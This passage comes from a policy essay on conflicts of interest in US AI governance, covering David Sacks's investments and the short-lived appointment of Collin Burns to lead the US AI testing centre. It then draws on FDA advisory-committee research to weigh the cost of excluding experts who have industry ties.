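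Sacks's investments also make it hard to predict which policies his financial interest would lead him to support. In July 2026 he argued against restricting Chinese AI models, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight*, saying the push for restrictions mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly". A critic could say he took this position because cheap Chinese models help the start-ups that venture capital firms own, while a supporter could say he believes in competition. Both explanations fit, and a claim of self-interest that fits every position a person takes can't be tested. To make it testable, someone would have to list his remaining investments, predict which policies would help them most, and check those predictions against what he argued for, including any cases in which he argued against his own interest.

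Sacks helped to make a policy that could benefit companies in which he had an interest. The public record contains the waiver's reasoning and counts of companies, but not the drafts of the order, what Sacks said about them or the value of each investment, so nobody outside the White House can tell whether his interest affected the policy.

### Collin Burns and the US testing centre

Governments can avoid these doubts by refusing to appoint people with company ties, but that has drawbacks. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but within days he was no longer in the post. Burns had left Anthropic, so this was a revolving-door appointment, not a dual role. The same reasoning about company ties applies to both.

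Accounts of Burns's removal differ. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org*, Mitchell (2026) reported that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the Commerce Department chose someone else. Mitchell also reported that a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, cited a Washington Post report that officials had asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Neither Mitchell nor MeriTalk quoted Burns.

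Anthropic was then in a serious dispute with the administration. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Someone removed because of Anthropic could therefore have been removed over a conflict of interest or over this dispute, and the two reasons are easy to confuse.

A conflict-of-interest objection to Burns would be about whether he could judge fairly. The centre would test Anthropic's models, and he might still have had shares in the company, friends there or hopes of going back. Officials with this concern would probably ask what he still owned, whether he could sell it and which tests he would have to leave to others, and they would ask the same about his time at OpenAI. A political objection would be about which side he appeared to be on. Selling his shares would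 not resolve it, and a former employee of a company that officials favoured would not face it.

The public evidence fits a political reason better than a conflict of interest. The department's statement didn't mention a conflict, and the reports don't describe any offer of divestiture or recusal. The account that MeriTalk cited mentions his work for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. The administration had also accepted much larger continuing interests, including Sacks's. Christiano, at the same centre, later relied on recusal when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

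But that evidence doesn't rule out a genuine concern about conflicts. A director is harder to recuse than an adviser, because the director sets priorities, signs off on results and manages the people who do the testing. People might also reasonably expect a recent employee to feel some loyalty to a company that was fighting the government. The department could have settled the question by stating its reason and applying the same rule to former staff of every developer. It could also have looked into his previous employers before choosing him, since his work history wasn't secret.

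His replacement, Chris Fall, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. The department said he would bring the scientific leadership the work needed. Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary and that the head of the centre's parent institute was already reviewing candidates. The post still had no permanent holder in November. Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

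The claim that Burns's removal caused all this should meet the same standard as claims about Clifford and Sacks. The centre already had a small budget, and its priorities had already changed under Trump. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for a plan to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the White House. Nobody can know whether Burns would have kept the centre publishing. With his removal, the centre lost a director who had worked at two of the companies whose models it tests, and it soon had to look for another.

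### The cost of keeping people out

The FDA's drug committees provide partial evidence of how excluding people with conflicts of interest affects a government's expertise. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, studied an act of Congress that effectively removed such people from the committees. Members' average expertise fell sharply, and they voted for approval more often. The law's supporters would have expected fewer votes for approval, if anything. Approval votes likely rose because the most expert members had also been the most critical, though other changes in those years may have contributed.

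The Tan Sheet's *Advisory Committees Free Of Conflicts May Be Unfeasible, FDA Review Says* reports that a review the FDA commissioned concluded that committees free of conflicts would be expensive and slow to assemble, and perhaps unfeasible in some fields. Lurie and colleagues were more hopeful, because seven of the 16 committees they studied had kept the share of participants with a conflict at or below 20%. Medicine has thousands of specialists in universities and hospitals, many of whom never work for a drug company. Far fewer people have tested a frontier AI model from the inside, so a strict ban on conflicts would make finding experts harder for an AI testing body than for the FDA.

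Exclusion can also deter people from applying. A researcher at an AI company may give up her unvested shares for a public job she expects to keep for several years. She is less likely to do so if the government might remove her in her first week because of an employer it knew about when it hired her. A clear rule, even a strict one, would at least let her find out whether she would be excluded before she leaves the company.

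Keeping conflicted experts can also discourage the people whose work they assess. *When the experts are biased* argues that scientists who expect bias against their field or institution may put less effort into their research and applications. Likewise, a small AI developer might not bother to share a model with a testing body it thinks favours its larger rivals.

Removing a director with ties to one developer can therefore raise or lower trust in the centre. With Burns as director, OpenAI or Google might have worried about what a former Anthropic researcher would do with their test results. After his removal, Anthropic had reason to wonder whether the centre would judge its models fairly. No survey of developers appears to have covered either concern. Recusing Burns from tests of Anthropic's models for a year would have addressed part of the first concern, and the centre could still have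 used his knowledge in the rest of its work.
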